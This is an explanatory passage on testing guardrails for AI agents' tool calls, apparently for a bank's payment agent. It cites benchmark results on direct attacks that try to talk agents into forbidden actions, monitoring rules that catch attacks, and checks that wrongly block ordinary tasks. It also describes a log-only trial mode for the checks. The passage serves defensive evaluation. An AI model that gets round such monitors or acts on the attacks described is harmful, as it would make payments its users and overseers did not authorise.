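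Four of the rules together raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. Without them, 78 percent of its failures produced no error from any tool, so most failures would not have appeared in an error log.

Tests should measure the effect of checks on useful calls as carefully as on harmful ones. In a second test by Sankar and colleagues, the agents had no permission to change anything. The researchers' program cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. CaMeL also stopped attacks but greatly reduced the number of tasks completed.

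*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each task in which a user tries to talk the agent into a forbidden action with a similar task that the policy allows. An agent gets credit for refusing the forbidden action only in proportion to its success on the allowed task. The two defences tested in the paper reduced failures under attack a little, but did not consistently improve this paired score.

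Even a fairly low rate of wrong blocks can be expensive because most calls are wanted. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded runs in which general monitoring rules flagged 70.1 percent of successful attacks and 29.3 percent of ordinary runs. If the bank applied rules with those rates to the 870 calls that passed its two checks, it would stop 14 of the 20 unwanted calls and about 249 of the 850 wanted ones. (The published rates are for whole runs, so this is only an illustration.)

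Blocking a call does less harm if the agent then makes a correct one. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) compares rejecting invalid calls with executing what the model evidently meant. When all the tools had been merged into one, executing the calls raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate by 69 percentage points, because the model had mostly requested the right action under its old name. With Qwen2.5-14B and a different design, rejecting the call and letting the model retry did better by 13 points. A bank should not guess what an invalid payment was meant to be, but if many of the calls it rejects are for actions it wants to allow, and they fail again on retry, it probably needs to fix the schema or the error message.

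Gupta's program has a mode for the trial in step 6. It makes and records every decision but lets all calls through. Staff can see how many calls they would have to review, and find a rule like the baggage check before it stops a customer's payment. The trial can't measure retries, because the agent never learns that a call would have failed.

The trial also has to be large enough to catch rare mistakes. If reviewers find no unwanted payments in 1,000 independent calls, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. The bank should repeat the test when it changes a rule or when many customers switch to a new model. The four airline rules also helped GPT-5.2 overall, but on three tasks they blocked calls and the model did worse than it did without them.
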